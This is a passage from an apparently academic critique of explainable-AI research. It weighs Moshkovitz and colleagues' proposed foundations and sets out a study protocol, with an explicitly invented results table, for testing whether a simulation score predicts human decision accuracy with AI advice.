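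The last criterion is looser than Moshkovitz and colleagues' argument elsewhere in the paper that human studies should measure performance, not whether users find explanations satisfying. A hospital study could meet the criterion as written even if it recorded only doctors' satisfaction, or had no comparison group because every doctor received an explanation. The faithfulness criterion, by contrast, may be too strict for decision support, since Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that faithfulness may not matter when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

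Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to three objections to putting foundations first. One is that many existing methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them rather than build theory around them. They reply that foundations can mean clear goals and tests for future methods. This seems right, because researchers need a test to decide which methods to discard.

Another objection is that quick, informal methods can help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. The reply is that neglecting foundations is shortsighted and wastes effort on dead ends, but this is a prediction offered with little evidence.

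The last objection is that deep learning produced useful methods long before anyone could explain why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress by measuring how accurate their predictions were. Explanation research has no equivalent measure. This is their best reply, and it suggests that the field needs a trustworthy measure of success more urgently than a formal definition of an explanation.

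### Checking a stand-in against decisions

Neither proposal explains how to test whether a stand-in measure ranks designs in the same order as people's decisions do. One way is the following protocol, which uses forward simulation and the used-car task with an AI that is wrong 25% of the time.

1. **Preregister the plan.** It should fix the payoffs, the intended users, the formula for the simulation score, and how much decision accuracy the team would accept losing by relying on that score.
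2. **Choose designs that are realistic rivals.** If some are excellent and others terrible, almost any measure will rank them correctly.
3. **Randomly assign each participant to one design and one task.** Half predict the AI's verdicts and half make decisions with its advice. Everyone judges the same cars for the same pay, and nobody sees the true answers. The explanations shouldn't state the AI's verdict, which the people making decisions see separately. Another group decides without AI.
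4. **Score the decisions.** The team calculates accuracy for right and wrong advice, then combines the two using the AI's real error rate.
5. **Compare the two rankings.** The team counts how many pairs of designs they put in the same order, and calculates how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the design with the best simulation score.

With six designs and 200 people per design for each task, plus 200 without AI, the study needs 2,600 people. At the $5 each that participants earned for deciding about meals, that is $13,000 before website fees. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

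| Design | Simulation score | Accuracy when AI is right | Accuracy when AI is wrong | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 75% | 86% | 34% | 73.0% |
| Feature attribution | 72% | 88% | 32% | 74.0% |
| Attribution with a list of facts the AI lacked | 70% | 86% | 56% | 78.5% |
| Similar cars | 66% | 84% | 52% | 76.0% |
| Empty explanation | 61% | 86% | 28% | 71.5% |
| Advice alone | 60% | 84% | 32% | 71.0% |

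The two measures have a correlation of 0.46 and put 10 of the 15 pairs of designs in the same order. A random ranking would get at least that many right 23% of the time. With six designs, a stand-in has to get at least 13 pairs right to beat chance at the 5% level.

Noise in the decision scores could explain some of the disagreement. To check, the team can randomly split the people who made decisions in half and see how often the halves agree. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the halves should agree on about 13 of the 15 pairs on average. The simulation score agrees with the decision scores on only 10, so noise probably isn't the whole reason.

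Choosing a design by simulation score would be a mistake here. The rule has the highest score, but its decision accuracy is 5.5 points below that of the best design and one point below the average of all six, so a random choice would do better on average. The simulation score does work for cutting the list to three, because the best design stays on the list. But a random shortlist of three would include that design half the time, so one success is weak evidence. The team should repeat the exercise with new designs before relying on the score even for screening.

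The same study can test other stand-ins with little extra work. The team can ask participants for ratings after their last decision and train an agent on the same cars and explanations.

A validation applies only to the AI and users it tested. If the AI's error rate in this example fell to 5%, and people responded to right and wrong advice as before, the plain feature attribution would become the best design, at 85.2%, and the simulation score would order 12 of the 15 pairs correctly. The team needs to repeat at least the decision half of the study whenever the AI's error rate changes substantially.
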